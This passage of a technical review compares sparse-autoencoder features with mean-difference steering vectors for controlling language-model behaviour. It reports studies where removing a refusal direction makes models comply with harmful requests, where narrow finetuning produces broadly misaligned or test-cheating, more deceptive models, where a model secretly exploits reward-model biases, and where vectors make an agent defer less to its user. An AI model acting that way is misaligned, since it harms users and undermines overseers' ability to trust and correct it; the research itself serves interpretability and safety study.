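Most of these gains are small in absolute terms. For sycophancy on Llama, the improvement from 18 to 24 points is three replies out of 50. The denoised method's settings were also chosen from 35 combinations of k and m, and the paper lists no separate prompts for making that choice. If 35 equally good settings varied independently by chance, the best would typically beat the average by six or seven replies. The settings share prompts and produce similar vectors, so the advantage from picking the best one is smaller here, but it could still explain much of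 the gain.

A control experiment gives some support to the ranking. When Zhao and colleagues amplified unselected features instead, steering generally got worse, although not for every concept and setting. They ran this control on probe directions, not mean differences.

### Targeting the features of the output

The methods so far use features of text that the model reads. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) examines features of the text that a steered model writes. The researchers added a vector, generated many short texts, and ran these back through the unsteered model and its autoencoder. They then compared each feature's average activity with its activity on texts generated without the vector.

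Adding a feature's decoder vector could have an effect quite different from the feature's apparent meaning. One feature was active on months in dates such as "1st of January", but adding its vector made Gemma 2 2B write the digits of years.

Chalnev and colleagues repeated the measurement for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any vector x:

predicted effects = xM + b

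Each column of the matrix M belongs to one feature and gives the direction that raises it fastest in the output. The list b contains the changes that the formula predicts regardless of the vector. To target feature j, they start from its column and subtract the direction associated with those general side effects:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

They tested this on nine goals, such as anger, weddings and London, by having the model continue the words "I think". GPT-4o mini rated how well each text met the goal and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. At the best strength for each method, targeting averaged 0.360 and the mean difference 0.217. Targeting scored higher on seven of the nine goals, but London alone, where it scored 0.54 and the mean difference 0.05, accounts for 38% of the total gain.

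This approach needs someone to pick one target feature. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, pick a whole set of them from contrast data:

1. Encode both sets of texts and subtract the average activities.
2. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, which tend to be too general.
3. Drop features that are most active on the special token at the start of every text. These often caused odd output.
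4. Keep a chosen number of the largest increases and the largest decreases.
5. Use the fitted formula to find a steering vector that should produce this pattern in the output.

The table shows average scores on the same nine goals.

| Vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Decoder vector of one feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| One feature, targeted | 0.365 | 0.347 |
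| Filtered set of features, targeted | 0.470 | 0.398 |

On both models, targeting a single feature achieves almost 60% of the full method's gain over the mean difference. That feature's plain decoder vector does worse than the mean difference. So the formula that predicts effects on the output probably contributes at least as much as the careful selection of features.

The advantage is less consistent on the larger model. The full method beat the mean difference on all nine goals on Gemma 2 2B, but lost on four on the 9B model, including anger and conspiracy theories. Praise, the goal closest to flattery, improved on both, from 0.17 to 0.59 on the 2B model and from 0.25 to 0.58 on the 9B. Soo and colleagues chose how many features to keep by trying different numbers, a setting the mean difference doesn't have.

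Better targeting doesn't stop strong steering from damaging the model's general abilities. On Gemma 2 2B, the damage began at a similar strength for every method. Fitting the formula to a new layer also requires a large collection of steered texts for that layer. Soo and colleagues worked at layer 12 because it was the only layer with published formulas.

### Selecting features by information

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, proposed a rule based on how often features are active, ignoring how strongly. If a feature is active in a share p of the target data and a share q of the comparison data, its Jensen–Shannon divergence is

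j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The divergence measures how much one learns about which dataset a sample came from by checking whether the feature is active. A feature active in 80% of one set and 20% of the other gives 0.28 bits. A feature active in 60% and 0% gives 0.40 bits, although the gap is 60 points in both cases, because an active feature now settles the question.

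Morise adds up the divergences of all the features and searches for a steering vector that minimizes the total, so that the steered activations resemble the target data. It uses the encoder and decoder weights to estimate how a push along one feature would change the activity rates of all the others. The algorithm adds features one at a time, choosing the one that should reduce the total most at each step, and skips any that would push the model too far from a reference set of ordinary text.

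The test was to make a model ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as its causes or alternatives. The score is the share of outputs that a judge assigned to the intended type, at the best settings that kept the output well formed. On Gemma 2 9B, the new method averaged 0.95 at layer 31, compared with 0.88 for denoised vectors. Both averaged 0.86 at layer 20, and prompting averaged 0.82. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method beat the denoised vectors on six of the seven types.

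Morise didn't test the plain mean difference, so these results don't show a gain over it. The baselines were denoised vectors, prompting and, in a separate safety test, a mean difference restricted to the features that changed most. The method used at least 10,000 generated texts for each type of question, and a plain mean difference might also do well with that much data.

In the safety test, a simpler version of the method chose some features with no obvious connection to harm. Of the ten most influential features, four responded to dangerous content or to phrases of agreement and refusal. The other six tended to respond to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Someone selecting features by their labels would probably have left out these six.

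### An autoencoder trained on differences

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a very small dictionary on the differences that make up a mean difference, whereas an ordinary dictionary has to cover everything in the model's activations. They match each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in a batch of negative texts and take the difference. They then train an autoencoder with only 16 features, about four of them active at a time, to rebuild these difference vectors.

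Because this autoencoder is trained on differences, it isn't fitted to inputs with the offset that caused the encoder's errors in the corrigibility test. It can also represent a decrease, such as less hedging, with its own feature. When Hiramatsu and colleagues computed mean differences, rescaled them and passed them through this autoencoder, the reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals.

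The autoencoders were built for medical text and for unsafe replies, at two layers in each of two models. This gave eight cases with 16 candidate directions each. A language model described how each direction changed the output. Other automated checks kept only directions that were relevant, had effects that matched their descriptions on new prompts, and didn't duplicate one another.

The filter kept 36 of the 128 directions. To find out how much the filter itself contributed, Hiramatsu and colleagues put 16 randomly chosen difference vectors per case through the same checks, and 13 of these 128 random vectors passed.

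They also measured how consistent each direction's effect was across prompts, by comparing descriptions of the effect. In the seven cases where any random vector passed the filter, average consistency was 0.24 for the mean difference, 0.30 for the random vectors that passed and 0.42 for the autoencoder's directions. Filtering alone therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement over the mean difference.

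Singular value decomposition, a simpler technique that finds the main axes of variation without training a network, did surprisingly well. It yielded 29 surviving directions with about the same consistency as the autoencoder's, although each axis had two chances to survive, one for each sign. The autoencoder has a clearer advantage for finer distinctions. In the one case tested with 128 features, it gave 33 usable directions, compared with 11 from the decomposition.

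The parts an autoencoder finds can also explain why a mean difference fails. The vector from safe to unsafe replies should have made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but in three of four cases compliance stayed the same or fell. The autoencoder found directions for calling a request illegal or withholding details, which partly cancelled the intended effect. Removing one of these directions raised the score on a benchmark of harmful compliance from 0.06 to 0.35 in an earlier layer of Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.01 to 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B. In later layers it made little difference. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the whole component along the direction, which can overcorrect when directions overlap.

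The method needs thousands of examples and many calls to a language model. The directions also vary somewhat with the random starting point of training, and nobody has checked their descriptions against human judgements. An earlier paper, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), shows that if training recovers only mixtures of the underlying concepts, steering one concept can change all the others.

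### When balanced data is enough

A researcher who can still change the contrast data should usually do that first. Making the flattering and plain replies equally long reduces the length feature's Δf from 1.5 to about zero and raises the cosine to 0.99 without a dictionary. It also removes length from the error term, which editing features can't do.

Prompts can be closely matched even for behaviours that researchers usually study with unrelated datasets. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on refusal took its harmful and harmless prompts from separate sources. It instead uses a language model to blank out the phrase that should make the model being studied decline, then fill the blank with a phrase that shouldn't, or the reverse. For example, a question about opening "my neighbour's car" might become one about "my own car".

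The combined methods are more useful when the data can't be changed, for example when the only examples of a rare behaviour are a few real conversations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* for small datasets. It removes features whose meaning is unrelated to the behaviour and adds related ones missing from the examples. They report that it substantially outperformed all their baselines, including finetuning. Selecting features by meaning can also remove a confound such as length, which a purely statistical rule would keep, but it relies on accurate feature labels.

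Even then, a dictionary isn't always necessary. For their topic-skewed data, Xenos and colleagues used a filter that relied only on the concept labels. It reduced the vectors' cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.85 to 0.07.

If researchers can change the data, they can also use a dictionary to find what to fix, as with the question marks in the harmful-intent prompts. They can then rebalance the data and compute an ordinary mean difference.

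## Choosing a method for a class of behaviour

Neither method is best for every behaviour. The direct comparisons come from separate studies, most of them on one or two small models, so they are little more than a guide to which method to try first. For several kinds of behaviour, adding a line to the prompt or training the model briefly works better than steering with either kind of vector.

### Output format

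A program can check whether a reply is valid JSON or entirely in lowercase, so formatting tests don't need a language model as judge. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, ran such tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To get the mean difference, Xie ran prompts with and without a formatting instruction and subtracted the average activations. To find features, Xie listed the most active ones at the last token of each kind of prompt and kept those that appeared only with the instruction. Xie then added one of the vectors at layer 31 while the model answered prompts without the instruction. The table shows the percentage of replies in the right format.

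| Format | Mean difference | Best single feature | Subject of that feature's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 97.6 | 43.9 | JSON |
| Lowercase | 95.6 | 92.2 | Audio or punctuation |
| Uppercase | 65.5 | 81.6 | Rules in user agreements |

The JSON gap is too large to be chance. The lowercase gap is tiny. Its percentages fit a test of 90 prompts, which would mean the two methods differed on three replies. Xie ran each test once, with a strength of 2 for the mean difference and 200 for the features. These strengths can't be compared directly because the vectors differ in length. Features often need different strengths from one another, so using 200 for all of them may have made some less effective.

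The mean difference probably suits JSON because JSON requires several things at once, such as braces, quoted names and commas. The average captures all of them, while a single feature may cover only some. Two other features with JSON labels scored 25.6% and 0%, and Xie suggests that combining features might do better. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt scored 67%, well above the best feature.

The labels did not predict which features would work well for steering. Features labelled as JSON did badly at producing JSON, while the best feature for uppercase had a label about user agreements. These agreements often have whole clauses in capitals, which may explain the link.

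Features failed completely when the instruction was to include or avoid a particular word. The most active features were nearly the same with and without the instruction, so the search found none to select. Each prompt names a different word, so the prompts share no single behaviour that a feature could represent.

For formatting, a written instruction should come first. It produced lowercase in 80% of replies and uppercase in 70%, so steering is useful mainly when the model doesn't follow the instruction. The mean difference is the better steering method to start with, and sparse autoencoder features are worth trying if it falls short, as it did for uppercase.

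### Multi-step reasoning

Xie also tried to make the base versions of Gemma 2 reason step by step through arithmetic word problems. Xie contrasted prompts with and without worked examples. Adding the feature at constant strength could make the model write "Since Since Since", so Xie let the feature's strength fade over the first eight or nine tokens.

The results below cover two of the four sets of problems. GSM8K problems take several steps, while most SVAMP problems are short. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output, which is generous.

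| Model and test | No steering | Mean difference | Opening word | Feature | Opening word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 ("If") | 18.9 | 18.4 ("Since") | 27.3 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.7 | 42.2 | 42.3 ("If") | 43.5 | 44.2 ("Since") | 48.5 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.4 | 58.7 | 58.2 ("First") | 52.2 | 51.6 ("to") | 69.7 |
| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 ("First") | 70.8 | 68.3 ("to") | 80.6 |

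The feature did better in seven of the eight comparisons across the four sets. The exception was GSM8K on the larger model, the hardest multi-step reasoning test that the model could do reasonably well.

Xie noticed that the mean difference made the 9B model begin its replies with "First", and tested supplying that word directly. The resulting scores, in the "Opening word" columns, were almost the same as those for the mean difference. The feature's scores were also within a point of those for its own opening word, "to", in seven of eight cases. "First" scores higher than "to" on GSM8K and lower on SVAMP, and the mean difference shows the same pattern against the feature. The comparison may therefore reflect which opening word suits which problems more than how well each method finds a direction for reasoning.

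The tuning also favoured the feature, because its scores of 52.2 and 70.8 come from different fading schedules, each the best for its own test.

Worked examples beat both methods every time, so there is little reason to steer for reasoning in general. Xie left out the chat version of the 9B model because its training already includes step-by-step reasoning. Steering is more promising for a specific fault, such as the repetitive loops that GPT-6 Astra's weight edit was meant to stop.

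### Output language

Choice of language is one of the better-tested classes of behaviour, and the two methods perform almost equally well on it. Wong and colleagues steered three models with the language features that their random-token filter found. They asked each model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, so only the steering vector could determine the language. The translation score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In a second task, the models had to answer, in another language, a question about an English passage. This task was scored with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

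| Average over three models | Translation | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Language named in the prompt | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| Mean difference | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| Language features | 21.8 | 19.4 |

The features' lead is small and doesn't hold in every case. On Gemma 3 4B, the mean difference scored higher on question answering (21.7 against 20.0). Xie found the two methods about equal in most of ten languages. Wong and colleagues also cite CLaS-Bench, a language-steering benchmark on which the plain mean difference consistently beat more complex methods.

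The more useful distinction is that the mean difference used parallel sentences (the same sentences in several languages), while the features needed text only in the target language. Ten sentences were enough to get similar results. Without the filter, the translation score on Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of about 19, because features that respond to any text dominated the vector.

Prompting was best for translation and worst for questions, where the models nearly always answered in English. Wong and colleagues suspect that the long English passage makes the model more likely to answer in English. The instruction came before the passage, so repeating it afterwards is the first thing to try. If that fails, a mean difference is the simplest remedy when parallel text exists. Without parallel text, language features are the better choice.

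### Refusal

Refusal is the best-known success of the mean difference. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

Refusal also appeared to involve only a few features. In an experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, two features were enough to approximate a known refusal direction. The texts that activated them most suggested that both were related to refusal, though one seemed to respond more to apologies. A contrast search on harmful and harmless prompts also ranked these two features highest. But the test covered only 100 prompts, and using more or fewer features made the approximation worse.

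In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues amplified refusal features in Phi-3 Mini. The model resisted more jailbreaks but did worse on general benchmarks, even on safe questions with no apparent connection to refusal. The researchers took this as a sign that refusal features are entangled with general abilities.

Hiramatsu and colleagues later found separate directions for calling a request illegal and for withholding details, which makes it seem less likely that a single direction controls refusal.

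A mean difference from closely matched prompts is the natural tool for studying refusal, because there is evidence for it across many models and it needs no dictionary. Anyone who uses a vector to make a deployed model more cautious should measure its effect on ordinary tasks as well as harmful ones. A refusal direction is a poor choice for detecting harmful requests, because the most important ones to detect are those the model fails to refuse. A probe trained on harmful intent doesn't have this problem.

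### Character traits and sycophancy

For traits such as flattery, mean differences have the longest track record. Panickssery and colleagues used them to steer sycophancy in Llama 2. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used them, as "persona vectors", to read traits from a model's activations. When finetuning changed a model's character, its activations shifted along the matching vector. The researchers could also use the vectors to flag training examples likely to cause such a change.

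The trait has to be narrow enough to have one direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for praise and false agreement, so each needs its own contrast data.

A sycophancy vector can also capture part of the format of the test used to build it, as one evidently did in Phi-3 Mini. Researchers computed the vector as a mean difference from multiple-choice answers, and steering with it made the model endorse eating candy for every meal. When they rebuilt the vector from three features, the model began by agreeing and then advised against the diet. None of the features was clearly about pleasing the user. One was active on answers to questions, some of them wrong. Another was possibly active on repeated phrases, and the third was active after the choice in a multiple-choice question. In two Gemma models, the researchers found no small set of features that reproduced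 sycophancy steering.

When the model read each of the four answers to a question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one of the features was most active on the correct answer 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The features did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so they may have represented correct exam answers rather than truth.

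#### One axis or five traits?

Traits may also be harder to separate in behaviour than in activations. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered an AI agent, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, towards autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The agent could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user a question. To get a direction for each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on feature activities and added up the features' decoder vectors, weighted by the probe's coefficients.

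Over 50 tasks, the autonomy vector reduced questions to the user from an average of 1.04 per task to 0.12 and increased other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But all five vectors, even the one for deference, made the agent ask the user less. Yap concluded that the vectors mostly affect a single tendency to act independently.

The scoring explains part of this result. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent asked no questions, even if it did nothing. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this score, although Yap found that they mainly suppressed activity. Yap points out that measures independent of the score, such as the number of other tool calls, also rose. For these two vectors, however, that rise was not statistically significant. The evidence for a shared tendency is therefore better for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors.

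Those vectors still made the agent do different things. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, compared with none before. With the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

Yap's study adds another case of a direction that predicts a behaviour well but steers it badly. The probes for risk-taking and tool use came from the same dictionary and layer and predicted their labels equally well, but the tool-use vector increased tool use while the risk vector only suppressed activity. Yap also found that adding the autonomy vector while the agent wrote its reply had no effect unless the vector was also added while the agent read the prompt. This may be specific to the model's unusual architecture, but it is easy to check in other models. Yap didn't test a mean-difference vector, so we can't tell from this study whether using the dictionary improved the vectors.

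#### What a persona is made of

Features are more useful for finding out what a broad trait consists of. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant character, roles it plays and characters in stories it writes. Using 42,500 samples, they kept features that were active often enough, differed between the settings and survived rewording of the prompt. They then steered with the candidates and had a language model describe the effects. Across three layers, 529 of about 69,000 features remained.

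Many of the assistant's features stayed active when the model played a role, but mostly not when it wrote characters in stories. A feature that made the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role, including a dog and a factory robot. A single mean difference between the assistant and a role would cancel such shared features, so it could not have revealed them.

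Danilov and colleagues also found two features associated with speaking as a character instead of describing one. These were rarely active in ordinary replies, but one was active in 23% of replies when users expressed stress. In some of those replies, the assistant became theatrical and added stage directions. Steering against the features restored its normal manner.

To check the effects, Danilov and colleagues used a mean difference between the assistant and the roles as a scale. Features that seemed to move the model towards a role also moved its activations along this scale, even after they subtracted the movement expected from simple overlap between the vectors. They confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B, which developed the theatrical manner over several turns, whereas Gemma adopted it at once.

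The mean difference remains the best-supported choice for steering or monitoring a trait that already has a name. The contrast data should show what the model does, because in the gambling study by Kocielnik and colleagues, vectors from descriptions of a trait changed self-reports but not behaviour. Measuring neighbouring traits is also worthwhile, since a vector for one trait can easily change another. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary helps identify the components of a trait.

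### Broad misalignment after narrow finetuning

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In June 2025, two groups looked for its cause inside models, one with sparse autoencoder features and one with a mean difference.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in single fields such as health or car maintenance. The car-advice model, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. To find out what had changed, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million features trained on activations from pretraining text:

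1. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after finetuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly.
3. They read the texts that activated those 10 features.

The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features were about sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the finetuned models better behaved. The change in this feature's activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and finetuning on wrong advice strengthens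 the characters who would give it.

Soligo and colleagues used mean differences instead, on much smaller open models. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's group took a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations on aligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned. Removing it made many misaligned models more aligned, so the vector was not specific to one finetuning dataset.

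Both groups therefore found directions that cause misalignment and carry over between finetuned models. Their other findings differ:

- **The features revealed what the misalignment consisted of.** Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while models trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. The mean difference combines such components, and nothing in the vector identifies the kind of character involved.
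- **The features responded before the model misbehaved.** The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, at which point the misalignment test still found nothing. Computing a mean difference from a model's own misaligned answers requires the model to have given some, although a vector from another model might serve.
- **The mean difference worked without a dictionary.** Soligo and colleagues could also choose a particular kind of misaligned answer and compute a vector for it, without depending on whether a dictionary had a matching feature.

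The early warning is promising but ambiguous. Misalignment appeared once 25% of health examples or 75% of code examples were bad, so the models trained on 5% bad examples never became measurably misaligned. A version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tests provides better support. It scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model, and it was more deceptive in separate tests.

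The groups used different models, so their results don't show which direction steers better. Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with features than with simpler methods, but they describe their case as fairly easy. They already knew the behaviour, could grade it automatically and compared models separated by only a short round of training.

Directions found before finetuning can still work afterwards. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. An honesty vector from the original model reduced the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. The vector also raised the finetuned model's score on an honesty test above the original model's, so it still controlled honesty even though it removed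 at most about half of the misaligned answers.

Further training worked much better in GPT-4o. About 120 examples of correct code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct but unrelated health advice reduced it to 0.5%. These models aren't directly comparable with Llama, but retraining is the obvious fix when the developer controls the weights. Sparse autoencoder features are better for diagnosing the problem, but a mean difference is a practical substitute when no dictionary exists.

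### Behaviours nobody has named

A mean difference needs two sets of texts, so researchers must already know what to compare. In 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that sparse autoencoders have a mixed record because their usefulness depends on whether the concept is already known. The disappointing results come from tasks such as detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance, where labelled data can supply a direction directly. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know which concepts matter, because the learned features provide a list of candidates that nobody has to specify first.

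Changes caused by training are an exception, because running the same texts through a model before and after finetuning gives two sets of activations without labels for any behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work showing that narrow finetuning leaves readable traces in the differences between these activations. Adding the differences back made the model write about the subject of the finetuning.

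Features can help interpret such a difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search on the finetuning data alone, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow finetuning shifted activations in similar ways on training and test prompts, which may explain this result. A person reading the texts that activate those 100 features might have suspected the problem, but confirming that the features caused it still required testing the behaviour.

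#### Descriptions in plain language

Natural language autoencoders have been an alternative to sparse autoencoders for this kind of work since May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. The first model receives a higher reward when the second rebuilds the activation more accurately. The method uses no labels and produces a paragraph of text instead of a list of features.

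They used the method to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They probably could not have collected contrast data for that mistake before they suspected it.

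One test also compared the two kinds of autoencoder directly. AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score replies during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Agents with natural language autoencoders could identify the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this bias with the others.

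Part of this advantage may arise because the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the model under investigation and so inherited its knowledge of the biases, while the sparse autoencoder learned only from general text. When the agents could search the pretraining data, which contained documents about the biases, a simple search worked well and the descriptions gave no further benefit.

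The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, they may name a king the text never mentions, though he belongs to the dynasty the text is about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and claims that recur across several tokens more than claims that appear once. They tested these rules only on claims about the text, because nobody can directly check claims about what a model was thinking.

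*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested what natural language autoencoders can recover from Qwen3-8B. The model identified a writer's native language or a book's period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But neither more training nor an improved design made the descriptions better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. On some tasks, long training made the descriptions worse even as the reconstructions improved. Rewarding accurate claims reduced errors, but this worked only in a short final phase of training because longer use made the descriptions vague. The method also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript.

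Natural language autoencoders can produce steering vectors without contrast data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a rhyme that Claude was planning, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made related edits, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two activations changed the rhyme about half the time. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions could often identify a concept after its contrast vector was added to the activations. Such descriptions might therefore help to interpret a mean difference when no dictionary is available.

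Both kinds of autoencoder are best used to generate hypotheses. A sparse autoencoder takes less compute to run over large amounts of text and gives exact activity values, while the other kind's descriptions can express ideas that a dictionary has no feature for. Once researchers have named a suspected behaviour, they can collect labelled examples and apply the usual methods.

### Five questions

The first question in the table takes the least work to answer. A researcher may end up with two directions, for example a probe for monitoring and a mean difference for steering.

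| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Would prompting or training do the job? | Use a prompt for format, language or topic, and training for a lasting repair | Consider a direction, for example when the model ignores the prompt or the weights can't be changed |
| Are there labelled examples, or can someone write them? | Start with a mean difference or a probe | Compare the model before and after training, or search a dictionary or plain-language descriptions, then collect examples |
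| Is the aim to read the behaviour and not to change it? | Train a probe and compare it with the mean difference on data from a second source | Steer with a mean difference, and try features chosen for their effect on the output |
| Does a dictionary exist for this model and layer? | Use it to look for confounds, and test its best features alongside the mean difference | Use a mean difference, and check the contrast data with the dictionary of a small open model |
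| Must a person understand the direction? | Break it into features, read the texts that activate them and confirm their effects by steering | Skip the dictionary unless the mean difference fails |

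## Checking a direction before relying on it

A few successful examples are weak evidence that a direction works, whichever method found it. Adding any other vector of the same size might have had the same effect, and an average can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Steering may also have made the model worse at other tasks. The checks below start with steering strength because a badly chosen strength makes all the later checks unreliable.

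### Strength

A good direction can look useless when tested at the wrong strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of activations at the layers where they steered, which was about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore changes Llama's activations substantially but barely affects Qwen's. Each method needs its own sweep of strengths, repeated for each model and layer.

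The chosen strength should be scored on prompts that weren't used to choose it, because picking the best of several strengths favours lucky results. This may have happened with the 35 settings tried for the denoised vectors.

For sparse autoencoder features, the dictionary can help predict how much strength a feature needs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) added the decoder vector of each refusal-related feature at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features tended to need less strength when their decoder vectors had a high average cosine similarity with their 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between this average similarity and the required strength was −0.546 across 73 features.

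Features with close neighbours are probably easier to steer because a push along one feature also pushes along its neighbours. If two decoder vectors have a cosine of c, adding α times one of them moves the activation by αc along the other. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as well aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other features. A crowded feature may therefore be easy to steer because it is less specific, but Khan and colleagues left the study of side effects to later work.

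The correlation of −0.546 was the strongest result. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, the correlation was −0.288, in Llama 3.1 8B it was about −0.2, and in Qwen3 8B it disappeared among the features that responded at all. Measuring crowding also saves little work in practice. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, trying strengths of 2, 3 and 5 would have been enough for 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also uses geometry to shorten the search over strengths and layers, but with mean differences.

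### Random directions

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output. To find out how much of an effect comes from the disturbance alone, researchers repeat the test with random directions at the same layer and on the same prompts. Wang, Dang and colleagues found this way that their joy vector worked no better than random directions at the layer where joy was easiest to detect.

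A fair random control turns the activation by the same angle as the tested direction and changes its length by the same amount. Giving the random vector the same length as the tested one doesn't always achieve this. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the added vector has length 5. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by 27 degrees and lengthens it to 11.2. If its cosine with the activation is 0.6, it turns the activation by only 17 degrees but lengthens it to 13.6. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles to the activation, so they can disturb the model differently from a direction that partly follows the activation.

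Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen included such a control in what they call a steering grid. Its rows are interventions (one feature, several features together, random directions) and its columns are strengths. Researchers who check a feature's label by steering usually test only one cell, the single feature at one typical strength.

Three features in Qwen3 1.7B had labels about philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and car instructions intact. When all three were subtracted together, 7 of 72 replies kept the format of an answer but filled it with meaningless codes, such as a recipe listing "Tomato Vc. 100+". The size of the disturbance can't explain this failure, because fifty random directions with a matching disturbance produced it in only 6 of 2,400 replies, and five other sets of three features never produced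 it.

However, the random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so a comparison should also include unsteered replies. A stricter control replaces the random directions with differences between the activations of unrelated texts, as in the perturbation experiment described earlier.

One row of the grid showed that changing a feature can have effects its label doesn't predict. The feature, from Gemma 2 2B, was active when the model disclaimed human feelings. Subtracting it reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. But the share of replies in which the model spoke as "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed as fluent as usual.

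In Qwen, *adding* a disclaimer feature reduced disclaimers from 88% of replies to 34%, and the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. This result is less clear because only 12 of 96 replies at that strength were free of obvious repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened all 50 of their top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch. Qwen's style mostly changed at strengths where the text was breaking down, so we can't estimate from this screen how common such switches are.

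### Single inputs

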